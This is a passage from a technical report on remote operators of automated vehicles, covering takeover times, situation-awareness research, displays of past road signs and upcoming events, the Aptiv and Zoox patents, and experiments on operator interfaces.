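| Poor vehicle handling | Steering and pedal data beside the screen capture | The operator steered to avoid a visible obstacle and misjudged the gap |

Video stored in the car can't replace a screen capture, because it can be sharper than what the operator saw and may include views the operator never opened. Memory is also a poor substitute, as the Cruise investigation found. Koopman recommends that remote centres log their communications during an incident and companies have a set procedure for preserving the technical data afterwards.

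An operator's wrong answer can have more than one cause. A blurred picture and an ambiguous question could each be harmless alone but together lead to a mistake. Investigators could test for this by showing the recorded session to other operators and changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt or the ten seconds of video before it.

In the Austin school bus case, the most useful record would be a recording of the agent's screen from when the agent connected to when they answered. If it clearly showed the flashing lights and stop arms, neither poor video nor context loss would explain the agent's "No", and the most likely explanations would be the agent's attention and the wording of the question. For Tesla's barricade crash, the first thing to check is the video from before the takeover. If the car passed no sign or other warning of the roadworks, the operator missed no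 history about them.

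## How long does a person need to understand a traffic scene they have just joined?

Nobody has published how long the agent in Austin looked at the school bus before answering "No". Whether five seconds would have been enough depends on how quickly a person can understand a street they have just seen. Most measurements of this come from a related situation, in which someone reads or plays a game in an automated car and then has to take the wheel.

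A person who has just joined a traffic scene can put their hands on the wheel in under two seconds. Working out where the surrounding cars are and how fast they are moving takes roughly ten to twenty seconds, sometimes more, and steering steadily can take more than half a minute. These times can't be added together, because they come from different experiments and drivers do some of these things at the same time. Because understanding the scene takes much longer than reaching for the wheel, a quick response to a request is weak evidence that the person has understood it.

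### Taking the controls

In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in 2013, drivers looked up half a second after the car's request, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about three seconds. Lu, Coster and de Winter cite these figures in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They add that drivers with five seconds before a collision braked and steered more abruptly than drivers with seven.

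Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the first deliberate use of the controls, such as turning the steering wheel by two degrees. Measured this way, takeovers take 2.72 seconds on average, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 520 averages from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

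The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time tend to use it. In experiments that compared a long deadline with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to drivers acting more slowly than they can when they see no need to hurry. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

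Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already done one takeover were about a second faster. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so 2.72 seconds is probably too low for someone's first attempt. The averages also leave out drivers who did not react at all.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automated system or read a newspaper, and took control when prompted. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they were travelling at 70 mph in ordinary motorway conditions and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Reaching for a steering wheel takes much less than 25 seconds, so the slowest drivers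 were presumably looking around first or still reading.

A June 2026 review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, covers 100 articles but uses the 2019 average instead of calculating a new one. It contrasts that average with a mean of 1.14 seconds, which the reviewers calculated from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded. They attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. The choice of drivers may matter just as much, since a manufacturer's test driver is presumably watching the road, while a volunteer in a simulator is often busy with something else.

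Liang and colleagues also warn against designing for the average takeover time. Most takeovers are quick, but a minority take very long, so a car that allows only the average time would leave slower drivers without enough. Recommendations from the experiments they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, that leaves drivers about 6 seconds after their first input to get past whatever lies ahead.

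### Driving steadily

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examined the minute after the automation switches off. The team analysed the results of 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a three-lane motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer for a minute before the automation came back on.

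The drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then many, and the car's position in the lane varied much more. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. Drivers whose automation had switched off because they looked away took 15 to 20 seconds to bring their attention back to the road ahead, and their attention remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

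The ten-second lull is hard to interpret. Merat and colleagues take it as the time the drivers needed to resume control, but there may have been little to correct at first, because the automation had been holding the car in the middle of its lane on a gently curving road. Steady steering also doesn't prove that drivers understand the scene, since they can keep to a lane without knowing that it ends in half a mile.

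### Understanding the traffic

Lu and colleagues tested how quickly people take in a traffic scene when they don't have to drive. They showed 34 volunteers animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars nearby. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When the screen went black, the volunteers placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

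The volunteers judged the lanes about as accurately after 3 seconds as after longer clips. Their counts of the cars stopped improving at about 7 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' positions at about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. This order makes sense, because viewers can judge a car's speed only by finding the car and then watching its position change. The volunteers' eye movements fit this explanation. Early in a clip, they looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked mostly at the road.

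Viewers may not know when they have seen enough. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough for them. In the main experiment, however, speed judgements were still improving at 12 seconds. Volunteers in that experiment who complained of too little time were not noticeably worse at placing the cars than the others, but the comparison included only about 30 people, so a weak link between complaints and accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

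These times are probably too short for real traffic. The volunteers came from an engineering university, knew that a test would follow each clip, and weren't tired or busy with something else beforehand. No car in the clips braked or changed lanes. But the task also required details a driver often doesn't need, such as the exact position of a car far behind.

Placing cars on a plan mostly tests perception, but a driver also has to recognise where a danger might be hidden. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues handed control to simulator drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. The drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as reliably as people who had been driving all along. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch road-safety institute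 SWOV, reports a simulator experiment in which participants played a game on a tablet before taking control. They looked at 29% of the hidden hazards with four seconds' notice and 47% with six.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarise earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. That is about enough time to count the cars, slightly too little to spot a hidden pedestrian, and much too little to judge how fast the other vehicles are going.

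### What researchers have found out about remote operators

The drivers in the takeover experiments were all sitting in the car, or a simulator, before they took control. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that research on awareness in automated driving had been limited to such people. They argue that a remote operator has a harder task, because the operator is absent from the scene and the video signal may be degraded. The operator will probably also need longer, but their experiment could not show how much longer, because they asked what people understood at the end of each clip, not how quickly they had understood it.

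They also criticise the usual way of measuring awareness, in which an experimenter freezes a simulation and asks a fixed set of questions. Someone might be aware of the weather but get no credit for it if nobody asks. The opposite problem seems more serious for context loss. If every question concerns the frozen picture, an operator who never saw the sign at the roadworks could get full marks. A fair test would also ask what happened on the road before the operator connected.

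Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to a remote operator's actual job in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*. The researchers, from the RISE institutes in Sweden and the truck maker Scania, recruited 15 people within Scania. In a session of about an hour and a half, each participant looked after ten simulated trucks travelling between two depots, keeping them evenly spaced and responding to alerts.

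The researchers arranged five events along the route. A bathtub blocked part of the road, and a truck requested permission to cross the side line to get past it. A puddle disrupted another truck's sensors, so the operator had to drive the truck through it remotely. One truck needed a remote driver to reach its loading bay, and another had a sensor fault and needed a command to stop safely. Roadworks caused delays but required no action.

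Several participants missed incoming alerts. A banner at the top of the screen disappeared after a few seconds, although the alert also stayed in a list until the participant dealt with it. Participants wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to drop one task for another. An operator looking after ten trucks can lose time before even opening the camera view. A takeover experiment with one driver and one car largely avoids this delay.

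Participants in the study by Andersson and colleagues found it natural to switch between monitoring, advising and driving, though the researchers had expected this to be hard work or at least slow. The participants said the effort came from the problems themselves. The researchers do not report how long anyone took to understand a scene. They had asked participants to think aloud, which could have slowed some decisions and improved others. The remote driving desk had a narrow view, and participants made little use of the other cameras because their pictures were on the neighbouring desk.

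These participants had an advantage over a robotaxi company's remote agents because they had been following the trucks before any request for help came in, and could see each truck's planned mission on the screen. A Waymo agent has not been following the car. Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds", like takeover time, measures how quickly people respond, not how much they have understood.

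### What carries over from the car

Some of the times apply to remote operators better than others, and the operator's task makes a big difference.

| Time measured in cars or on video | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel: 1.5 seconds | Similar for an operator already at the controls, longer for one who has to change desks | Irrelevant, since the operator only clicks or types |
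| Steady steering: 35 to 40 seconds | Uncertain, because starting from a standstill is easier but latency and a flat picture make steering harder | Irrelevant, since the ADS steers |
| Number and position of nearby cars: 7 to 12 seconds | Probably at least as long in busy traffic | Needed if the answer depends on the traffic |
| Relative speeds: 20 seconds or more | Needed before joining or crossing moving traffic | Less important if the ADS checks for a safe gap |

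The people who watched Lu and colleagues' clips were in the situation closest to a remote operator's. They sat at a monitor, felt no motion and knew nothing about the drive before the clip began, so their times are a reasonable first estimate of how long an operator needs to take in the present scene. A city junction with cyclists and pedestrians would probably take longer, and an empty street with one parked van might take much less.

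The takeover experiments are a poorer match because the driver has been in the car throughout the journey. Someone reading a newspaper in an automated car still feels it brake, glimpses cones at the edge of the road, and knows where the car is going. Merat and colleagues ended every drive with an incident that closed two of the three lanes, and electronic signs showed warnings in advance. Even a fairly inattentive driver had a chance to read one. A remote operator who connected just after the last sign might see three open lanes and not know that two were closed ahead.

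But the remote operator often has more time than the driver. A car at 70 mph keeps approaching an obstacle while its driver works out what is happening, whereas a robotaxi stopped behind a van can usually wait another half a minute. In this respect, Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers are a better guide than the 2.72-second average, which includes many emergencies.

Remote operators can't always take their time, though. Waymo's cars may still be moving while a request is open, and a car that has stopped in a live lane holds up everyone behind it. Other requests may also be waiting. Even an operator with no such pressure has to decide when to stop looking, and will probably answer as soon as the scene seems clear. The pilot test with the clips suggests that a scene can seem clear before the viewer has taken in everything useful.

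### Why looking longer cannot recover a sign

In the clip experiment, different groups watched a shorter or a longer version of each traffic situation. Both versions ended at the same moment, but the longer one started earlier. The longer version gave better speed judgements in 23 of the 24 situations. This result shows the benefit of seeing earlier events, not that an operator who joins late and looks for long enough will eventually know as much as someone who was there.

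An operator who watches live video for 20 seconds instead of 7 sees 13 more seconds of what happens after connecting, but nothing from before. That is enough to judge the speed of a passing car, because the car keeps moving after the operator connects, but it doesn't help with a sign the vehicle has already passed. The experiment also didn't test whether volunteers could cope with something that had already left the scene, because everything they had to report was still there at the end of the clip.

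In the roadworks example with the pilot-car sign, the operator has seen the cones and the empty lane after five seconds. After a minute, the operator may also have counted the cones, noticed a worker by the verge and read the name on a parked digger. The operator now knows the present scene very well but still doesn't know about the instruction to wait. The extra time could even make the mistake more likely, because a lane that has stayed empty for a minute looks safer than one that has been empty for five seconds.

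Waiting helps when the missing information appears again. The pilot car may eventually arrive with a line of traffic behind it, which shows the operator how the lane works. A traffic light changes again, and a worker who has turned away may turn back and repeat a signal. But the operator has to wait long enough, and has no reason to wait if nothing on the screen suggests that a fact is missing. Andersson and colleagues make a similar point about responsibility for remote driving errors, warning that the lack of information may become evident only afterwards, for instance when investigators have established what happened in an accident.

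The operator therefore has to learn about the sign from stored images, the vehicle's own data or another person. Reading a short line of text might take two seconds, while watching the last half-minute of video at normal speed takes far longer than many sessions last. Experiments with more informative takeover requests, and research on how people resume interrupted work, give some idea of whether the extra time is worthwhile.

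## How would a display of past road signs and coming events work?

The software has to record road signs throughout the drive, before anyone knows which ones an operator will need, because a car that starts recording when it stops has already passed them. It must read each sign, work out where its rule applies, and store that rule until it ends. Researchers have built most of these steps separately, usually to help the car obey signs rather than to inform a remote operator.

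### From a sign to a stored rule

Software first has to find the sign in the camera picture and read it. One frame may be blurred or half hidden, so comparing several is more reliable. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for temporary speed limits at roadworks. It accepts a speed sign only after tracking it for at least 15 frames and reading it consistently in at least 80% of them. In 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs, it misread no numbers and raised one false alarm, but it found only 21 of the signs. Night-time rain and heavy fog caused many of the misses. Roadworks tend to repeat their signs, so in nine of the ten recorded drives the system still found at least one.

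Electronic message boards are harder to read because their lights flicker faster than the eye can see, so a camera may record only part of the text. The researchers came across seven boards. The system read the correct limit from the three the camera captured clearly, but could not reliably read the four blurred or partial ones.

The software then places the sign on the map by estimating its distance and direction from the car and adding them to the car's own position. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a field experiment with 34 mapped signs, in which one model named each sign's category and another wrote out the rule in words. One of these rules was that vehicles must not exceed 25 km/h on the road. The paper is about recognition, not remote operation, but an operator's display also needs a short sentence tied to a position.

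Working out which lanes a sign applies to is harder than reading the sign. One Chinese sign reserves the innermost lane for buses between 17:00 and 19:00 on working days, so the software needs the text, the lane layout and the time. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Regulate*, trained a model that takes images and text to reason step by step before naming the lanes. On a test set of 1,076 samples, about 88% of the rules it extracted were correct, but only about 72% of its answers had both the rule and the lane right. An earlier model extracted rules slightly more accurately, at 89%, but only 64% of its answers had both right. Both models had an easier task than software in a car on the road would, because the researchers pointed out the sign and supplied the lane layout.

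Mapmakers can work out in advance which lanes a permanent sign applies to. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents detailed maps that link every sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs. A car with such a map only has to identify its lane to find the signs that apply.

If the map gives a limit of 50 km/h and the camera has just read 30, either could be wrong for this car. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) explains that maps lack roadworks limits and the variable limits on electronic signs, while a camera can miss a sign behind a lorry. A small plate under a sign may restrict the limit to one lane or class of vehicle, and some limits apply only to an exit lane.

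The software therefore needs an order of precedence. A reasonable order would put a temporary limit above a permanent one for the stretch it covers, and a sign for the car's own lane above a general sign. The software should keep the permanent limit in memory, because it applies again when the roadworks end. If these rules don't settle the conflict, the display should show both values and where each came from.

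Each stored rule also needs an end condition. A new speed sign replaces the old limit, and a sign marking the end of a restriction cancels it. The bus lane opens to other traffic at 19:00. A turn ban ends once the car leaves the junction, and a limit on one street usually stops mattering when the car turns into another.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested driving software in simulation on the rules of 34 signs, three of which only end an earlier restriction. The researchers gave one program a store for the active sign and its value, so that it could keep following the rule after the sign was out of view. When they hid the identity of every sign, both in the scene and in the store, the share of runs in which the program obeyed the sign fell from 90.3% to 28.9% across 580 matched runs. The program clearly relied on the signs, but the test does not show how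 much it relied on memory, because the researchers removed both sources at once. At one type of pedestrian crossing, it obeyed the rule every time even without the sign, since the road markings and pedestrians were still visible.

*Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests memory more directly. Its software maps the road in squares about 22 metres wide and copies the lanes and rules near the edge of each square into the next. Without this copying, its score for correctly mapping lanes, rules and the links between them fell from 70.4 to 39.9 out of 100. Some of that drop probably came from broken lane lines rather than lost rules. A speed limit that applies for a kilometre would have to be copied more than 40 times, and each copy could introduce an error.

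Finally, the operator has to see the rule. A useful entry might read "30 km/h, temporary. Sign 240 m back, 65 s ago. Front camera." The age is in seconds because the testers at Einride found clock times hard to interpret. The last item is the entry's source, which could be a camera, a map or a colleague's note. A small picture of the sign, cut from the recording, would let the operator check the reading quickly. It would be especially useful for wordy signs, such as the instruction to wait for a pilot car, which may not fit any of the software's categories.

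### Coming events

For coming events, the software applies the same steps to the road ahead. It checks the next few hundred metres of the planned route and lists what the operator may have to deal with. It gets turns and the destination from the route, and the car's next manoeuvres from the ADS's plan. Junctions, crossings and permanent changes of speed limit come from the map. Other vehicles can report obstacles and temporary signs that the map lacks.

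Every entry needs a position, a lane, a source and an end condition, which is usually the moment the car passes the event or leaves the route. The display can sort the entries by distance. Dividing distance by speed gives the time remaining, so a crossing 120 metres ahead is 15 seconds away at 8 metres per second. A stopped car has no meaningful arrival time, so its display should show the distance in metres.

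Some past signs belong in this list too. If a car has driven 240 metres since passing a "Left lane ends in 300 m" sign, the lane ends 60 metres ahead. "Left lane ends in 60 m" is more useful to an operator than the sign's original text and its age, because the operator doesn't have to do the subtraction.

The ADS's plan is easy to draw on the video, where an operator can see at once what the car is about to do. The remote assistance screen in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) marks the obstacle that caused the request and projects the car's future path onto the road. The path lengthens as the car speeds up, and a virtual red wall appears in front of the car when it brakes.

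But the ADS's plan may be based on a mistake. If the ADS missed the sign for the end of the left lane, its planned path will continue straight along that lane, and drawing the path on the video could make the mistake more convincing. The plan also stops applying when a remote driver takes control. The display should then remove the path but keep the crossing and the end of the lane, which are still there. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an interface for remote control at roadworks that notifies the operator when the vehicle has taken over again.

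Reports from other vehicles can fill gaps in both lists. A car that came through ten minutes earlier may have read a sign that a lorry hid from this one, and Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest sharing information about roadworks for this reason. Reports go out of date at different rates, because a delivery van has probably left after half an hour but a collapsed road surface is still there. The software therefore needs an expiry time for each kind of report, and it should withdraw a report of a blocked lane when another car drives along that lane.

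### Four ways to show the history

The designer has to choose how to present this information. A status display lists the rules in force now, an event timeline lists what happened in order, a replay shows the recording, and a one-line message gives only the reason the car stopped. The reading times below are rough estimates, assuming two seconds per short line of text.

| Display | Time to take in | Data needed | What it omits |
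|---|---|---|---|
| Status display with four entries | 2 seconds for one entry, 8 for all four | Recognised signs with their lanes and end conditions | Signs the software missed, and the order of events |
| Replay | Length of the recording divided by the playback speed | Stored video or other sensor data, and a link fast enough to send it | Anything before the recording starts or outside the chosen view |
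| Event timeline with ten entries | 20 seconds to read in full | A log of signs, stops, attempts and advice | Events the software did not log, and which rules still apply |
| One-line reason for the stop | 2 seconds | The ADS's own explanation | Everything that did not cause the stop |

The main advantage of a replay is that the software doesn't have to interpret what it has recorded. An operator can spot things that a status display can't show, such as a sign that the ADS missed or a police officer's raised palm, which is unlikely to have a category of its own. However, the operator has to notice the sign, remember it and judge whether it still applies.

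Video also takes far more data than text. A status entry without a picture takes a few hundred bytes, while 65 seconds of video takes about 33 megabytes at 4 megabits per second, a plausible rate for compressed video. Playing that video at four times normal speed requires 16 megabits per second on the same link that carries the live video, unless the car has sent the clip in advance or leaves out some frames.

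A timeline is best for questions about order, such as which car reached the junction first or how often the ADS has tried to pass a lorry. It is a poor way to find the current limit, because the operator has to search the list for the latest speed limit sign and check that nothing has cancelled it.

The one-line reason is the easiest to build into an existing system. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, a session begins with a short message, such as "Lane blocked". In one scenario, the operator accepts the task, opens the details and the live video, and answers whether the vehicle can proceed. If the answer is "yes", a window appears for checking the prerequisites. That window would be a good place to show a rule still in force, since the operator would see it just before the answer took effect.

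These displays can also work together. Clicking a speed limit in the status display could open the five seconds of video in which the car approached the sign. Most operators would only read the limit, but those who doubted it could check it without searching a long recording.

### The Aptiv and Zoox patents

Two companies have patented ways of showing a vehicle's recent past to a person who is about to help or take over. A patent describes a design but doesn't show that the design helps or that anyone uses it.

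The version from Aptiv, a supplier of vehicle technology, is for a person who takes over an automated car and may not have been watching the traffic. *Object position history playback for automated vehicle transition from autonomous-mode to manual-mode* (Mangal and Laur, 2021) proposes a short replay of the positions of surrounding objects, perhaps viewed from above. The replay would show, for example, that another driver has been swerving between lanes behind the car. The software gives each object a threat level, highlights the dangerous ones and blurs or removes the rest. It might highlight only one or two objects if the person must take control in three seconds, and more if they have fifteen.

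The replay runs faster than the events did. In the inventors' example, it starts three seconds before the takeover begins and runs at three times normal speed until it catches up with the present. This takes 1.5 seconds, during which the person sees the original three seconds plus the 1.5 that pass during playback. The inventors give the total time as 4.5 seconds, but that is the amount of recording shown. In general, the catch-up time is the length of the original recording divided by one less than the playback speed.

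The design suits moving traffic better than road signs. The objects it tracks include vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signals, but it removes those that pose no threat of collision, which could easily include speed signs. In the example, the memory also discards data more than 25 seconds old.

One of the robotaxi company Zoox's patents for remote operators, *Predictive teleoperator situational awareness* (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2019), describes a screen with a three-dimensional view, an overhead view and video. An alert bar shows the problem, such as a construction zone, and the software's confidence about it. Arrows show where a moving person is likely to go.

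A "Replay" button opens a timeline of the car's confidence over the last 30 seconds. The operator can pick a moment when confidence fell and see the sensor data from that time. In the patent's example, the laser scanner detected a person five seconds ago, but the video does not show that person. The operator might conclude that the camera has been knocked out of position or its view is too narrow. A status display of road signs would not reveal this.

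The 30-second window is only an example. The inventors also mention 10 seconds, five minutes and an hour, and saving data at intervals to reduce the amount stored. The car could instead keep data for as long as a condition lasts, such as while it is in a construction zone. This is the most promising option for road signs, because the recording would last as long as the situation the sign describes. It works only if the car recognises the construction zone early enough to record the sign.

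The software may also show the replay before anything else, but this would delay the operator's view of the present scene, which might have changed. A learned model can choose what to show, and its training may reward quick guidance and few clicks. Such a model could learn to leave history out, because an operator who never opens a replay answers faster. The inventors also propose training the model on whether the car then got past the problem, which would partly correct for this.

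In Zoox's design, a car may ask for help as it approaches an area where other cars have recently asked for help. The system can also compare a new request with earlier ones from other cars and offer the operator a previous answer to accept, reject or modify. This saves time when the situations match. But two sets of cones can look almost identical to the sensors even if only one has a sign telling drivers to wait, so the comparison would need to include signs the car has already passed.

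A related patent, *Teleoperator situational awareness* (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2022), describes a car that stores its confidence level with some of its sensor data and sends both when it requests help. A table in the patent lists the data streams, including replay, that an operator may need for each possible action, such as reclassifying an object or relaxing a road rule. An operator especially needs to know which rules apply before letting a car break one.

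### A sign that is 65 seconds old

An invented example shows how much the choice of display can matter. A car passes a temporary 30 km/h sign on a road where the usual limit is 50. It drives on at 8 metres per second for 30 seconds, then stops behind a fallen pallet 240 metres past the sign. After 20 seconds it asks for help, and a remote driver connects 15 seconds later. The car passed the sign 65 seconds ago, and the sign is now far out of view.

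A 30-second replay misses it because the car stopped 35 seconds before the driver connected. The replay shows only a stationary car behind a pallet. Aptiv's example memory of 25 seconds would miss it too.

A replay of all 65 seconds at four times normal speed takes about 16 seconds, or about 22 if it continues until it catches up with the present. It still starts a moment too late, because the car is already level with the sign. If the sign becomes readable from 40 metres away, the replay has to start five seconds earlier and takes 17.5 seconds. The sign is then readable for only 1.25 seconds at the beginning, when the driver doesn't yet know what to look for.

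A timeline has three relevant entries, for a sign 65 seconds ago, a stop 35 seconds ago and a request 15 seconds ago. The driver would find the speed limit in about six seconds if the log isn't full of other events. The one-line reason is "Lane blocked", which is true but omits the speed limit.

The status display shows the 30 km/h limit as soon as the driver connects, and the driver can read it in about two seconds. If the driver then spends a minute planning a way around the pallet, the vehicle will have passed the sign more than two minutes earlier, but the sign will still be 240 metres back. Distance is therefore a better guide than age to whether a speed limit still applies, while age matters more for a gesture or a blocked lane.

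The result depends on what the driver needs to know. If the sign had been a police officer's signal to wait, the status display would probably have been empty, and only a long enough replay would have shown the signal.

### Errors in the display

The status display works in this example only because the software read the sign. If the software misses a temporary speed limit sign, the display shows no temporary limit, and the operator may reasonably conclude that there is none. The display can reduce this risk by showing when the software may have missed a sign, for instance "No speed sign read in the last 400 m" or "Front camera blocked for 4 s".

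The risk is greater if the display gets its signs from the software that drives the car. Any sign the ADS misreads will then also be wrong on the operator's display, although the operator is supposed to provide a second opinion. A separate sign reader might catch some errors, but rain and glare would affect both readers if they used the same camera. A report from another car, or a clip the operator can check, is more independent.

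A display can also show a real sign that applies to another road. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* illustrates this with a photograph of several signs, some of which relate to a parallel road. An automated system might treat them all as relevant. If a car on a slow service road detects an 80 km/h sign on the main road beside it, a remote driver who trusts the display could drive much too fast. A picture of the sign would not reveal the error, since the software read the number correctly, but a small map showing where the sign stands might.

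Besides missing signs, a display can keep showing rules that have expired. The system built by Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tracks whether a car is outside a work zone, approaching it, inside it or leaving it. To prevent the state from flickering, confidence must reach 0.70 before the car counts as inside and fall below 0.45 before it counts as leaving. In 490 recorded sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the periods inside a work zone, but it was much worse at identifying when they began and ended. The time that both the system and human annotators marked as "inside" was 47% of the time that either marked. For "leaving", it was 9%. People also find it hard to say exactly where a work zone ends, so the low figure is not entirely due to software error.

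When the cones stop but no sign has cancelled the speed limit, a display should show that the end of the limit is uncertain. It could turn the entry grey and add "may have ended". The operator would then know to look for other evidence, such as the speed of the traffic.

A longer list is also more likely to contain an error. If each of four entries is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). To get the whole list right 97% of the time, each entry would need to be right about 99.2% of the time. With the 72% that Luo and colleagues achieved for rule and lane together, all four would be right only about 27% of the time.

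Errors are unlikely to be independent, because heavy rain or a dirty lens affects every sign the car passes. For the same accuracy per entry, more than 89% of displays would then be fully correct, but the faulty ones would tend to contain several mistakes. The calculation also leaves out signs missing from the list. It still gives a good reason to keep the list short. With two entries instead of four, both would be right about 94% of the time, and the operator would have half as much to read.

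## Do added displays improve understanding and decisions?

A display that correctly lists every past sign may still not help, because the operator may not read it, may take too long over it, or may look at it instead of the road. In experiments, some other additions to the screen helped people notice or remember particular facts, but one doubled the time people took, and an extra camera view made their awareness worse. None of these experiments compared operators who could see past signs or a replay with operators who could not.

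### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known version of the freeze-and-question test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screen, asks the questions and checks the answers against the simulation's data. At the roadworks with the pilot-car sign, the questions might be how many cones there are, who may use the open lane and what will come along it next. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Some experimenters ask the questions after the task instead, which avoids the interruption but also tests memory. Experimenters write their own questions, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

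*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) presents a test for people who watch driving videos remotely. It covers four themes: the surroundings, possible hazards, driving actions and other road users. It does not cover the drive's history, so a display of signs the vehicle has already passed could prevent a serious mistake without changing the score much.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), originally designed for pilots, people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand. Someone who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 scores 5. If demand rises to 7, the score falls to 3, even though the person understands the scene as well as before. SART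 also can't detect context loss in operators who don't know they have missed a sign.

Neither method shows whether the operator would have given the vehicle the right answer. To find that out, the experimenter has to set a task with a correct decision and record both the operator's decision and the time it took.

### Does more information take more time?

Graf designed an interface for remote operators taking over a vehicle, noting that they, unlike a driver in the car, do not know its history. Even so, the interface mainly showed the current situation. The main screen combined camera images with a highlighted obstacle, the speed limit and any roadworks ahead. A touchscreen below it showed laser-scanner data, a map, the destination and the probable paths of other road users.

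Eighteen people assessed recorded city scenes, with and without this interface, in which an obstacle blocked the car's path or the road was closed. They touched a button when they felt they understood the situation well enough to take over, and then answered SAGAT questions. They got 51% right with the interface and 31% without it, but they took 35 seconds to touch the button with the interface and 17 without it. They rated their mental workload about the same in both conditions.

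The extra time may explain part of the improvement. People who took longer scored higher, by about half a percentage point per second. At that rate, the 18 extra seconds would account for nine points of the 20-point improvement. This is a rough estimate, because people who look longer may also be more careful in general. Graf calculates that an average operator would need up to 50 seconds to reach a score of 60%.

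A second experiment in the same thesis fixed the viewing time. Fifteen people watched a simulated car approach a junction where roadworks blocked its way. In some trials, a warning symbol on the video marked each place where the software had probably misidentified something. The software finds these places by generating a picture from its own labels and comparing it with the camera's picture. After seven seconds, people scored 40% on the SAGAT questions with the symbols and 10% with plain video. After ten seconds, they scored 80% with the symbols. Graf reports the ten-second score for plain video as 37.5% in a table but 50% in the text.

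Each of these averages comes from only four or five scores, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The result still suggests that a small addition can help quickly if it points to the reason for the request. But the software can mark only what is in the current picture, so it would not have marked a sign behind the car.

Hiding information may also save time. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, compared a static interface, which always showed all its elements, with a dynamic one that hid some of them while the car was driving itself. Both showed the present scene, the car's status and predicted path, and the route. Thirty-six people guided a car about 50 metres through a neighbourhood by clicking on photographs of the road. They took 77 seconds on average with the static version and 65 with the dynamic one, which they also rated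 as easier to use.

However, all participants used the static version first and then repeated the same drive with the dynamic one, so they may have learned the task. A third of them saw no difference between the two versions, which makes practice the more likely explanation. The experiment did not measure awareness.

### Do people take in the facts on a display?

In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) tested displays for drivers rather than remote operators, but with a much larger sample. They showed 225 people a 61-second video from an automated car on a motorway. After 50 seconds, the car reached roadworks and asked the viewer to take over. Each of eight groups of 25 people saw a different version of this request, and a ninth group saw none.

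The simplest version was a warning with a countdown. The next added the reason for the warning, and the more detailed ones added facts such as the speed limit, the distance to the takeover point and the positions of nearby vehicles. The most detailed version also highlighted road signs and other things in the scene. Four of the eight groups also heard spoken messages. All of the information was about the present and the roadworks just ahead.

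Afterwards, the viewers had to say how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit there was, whether their car had overtaken a lorry, and what colour the car in front was. The group without a request averaged 1.72 correct answers out of four. The other groups averaged between 1.12 and 1.84, and none did reliably better than this group. The groups with only a general warning or a reason scored lowest.

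The displays did make people feel better informed. Viewers who received no request rated the car 2.4 out of 5 for warning them sufficiently, while the other groups rated it between 3.6 and 4.3. Self-rated situation awareness, measured with SART, rose from 16 to 22 with the most detailed visual display. A company that asked operators only whether they liked a display could easily choose one that didn't improve their understanding.

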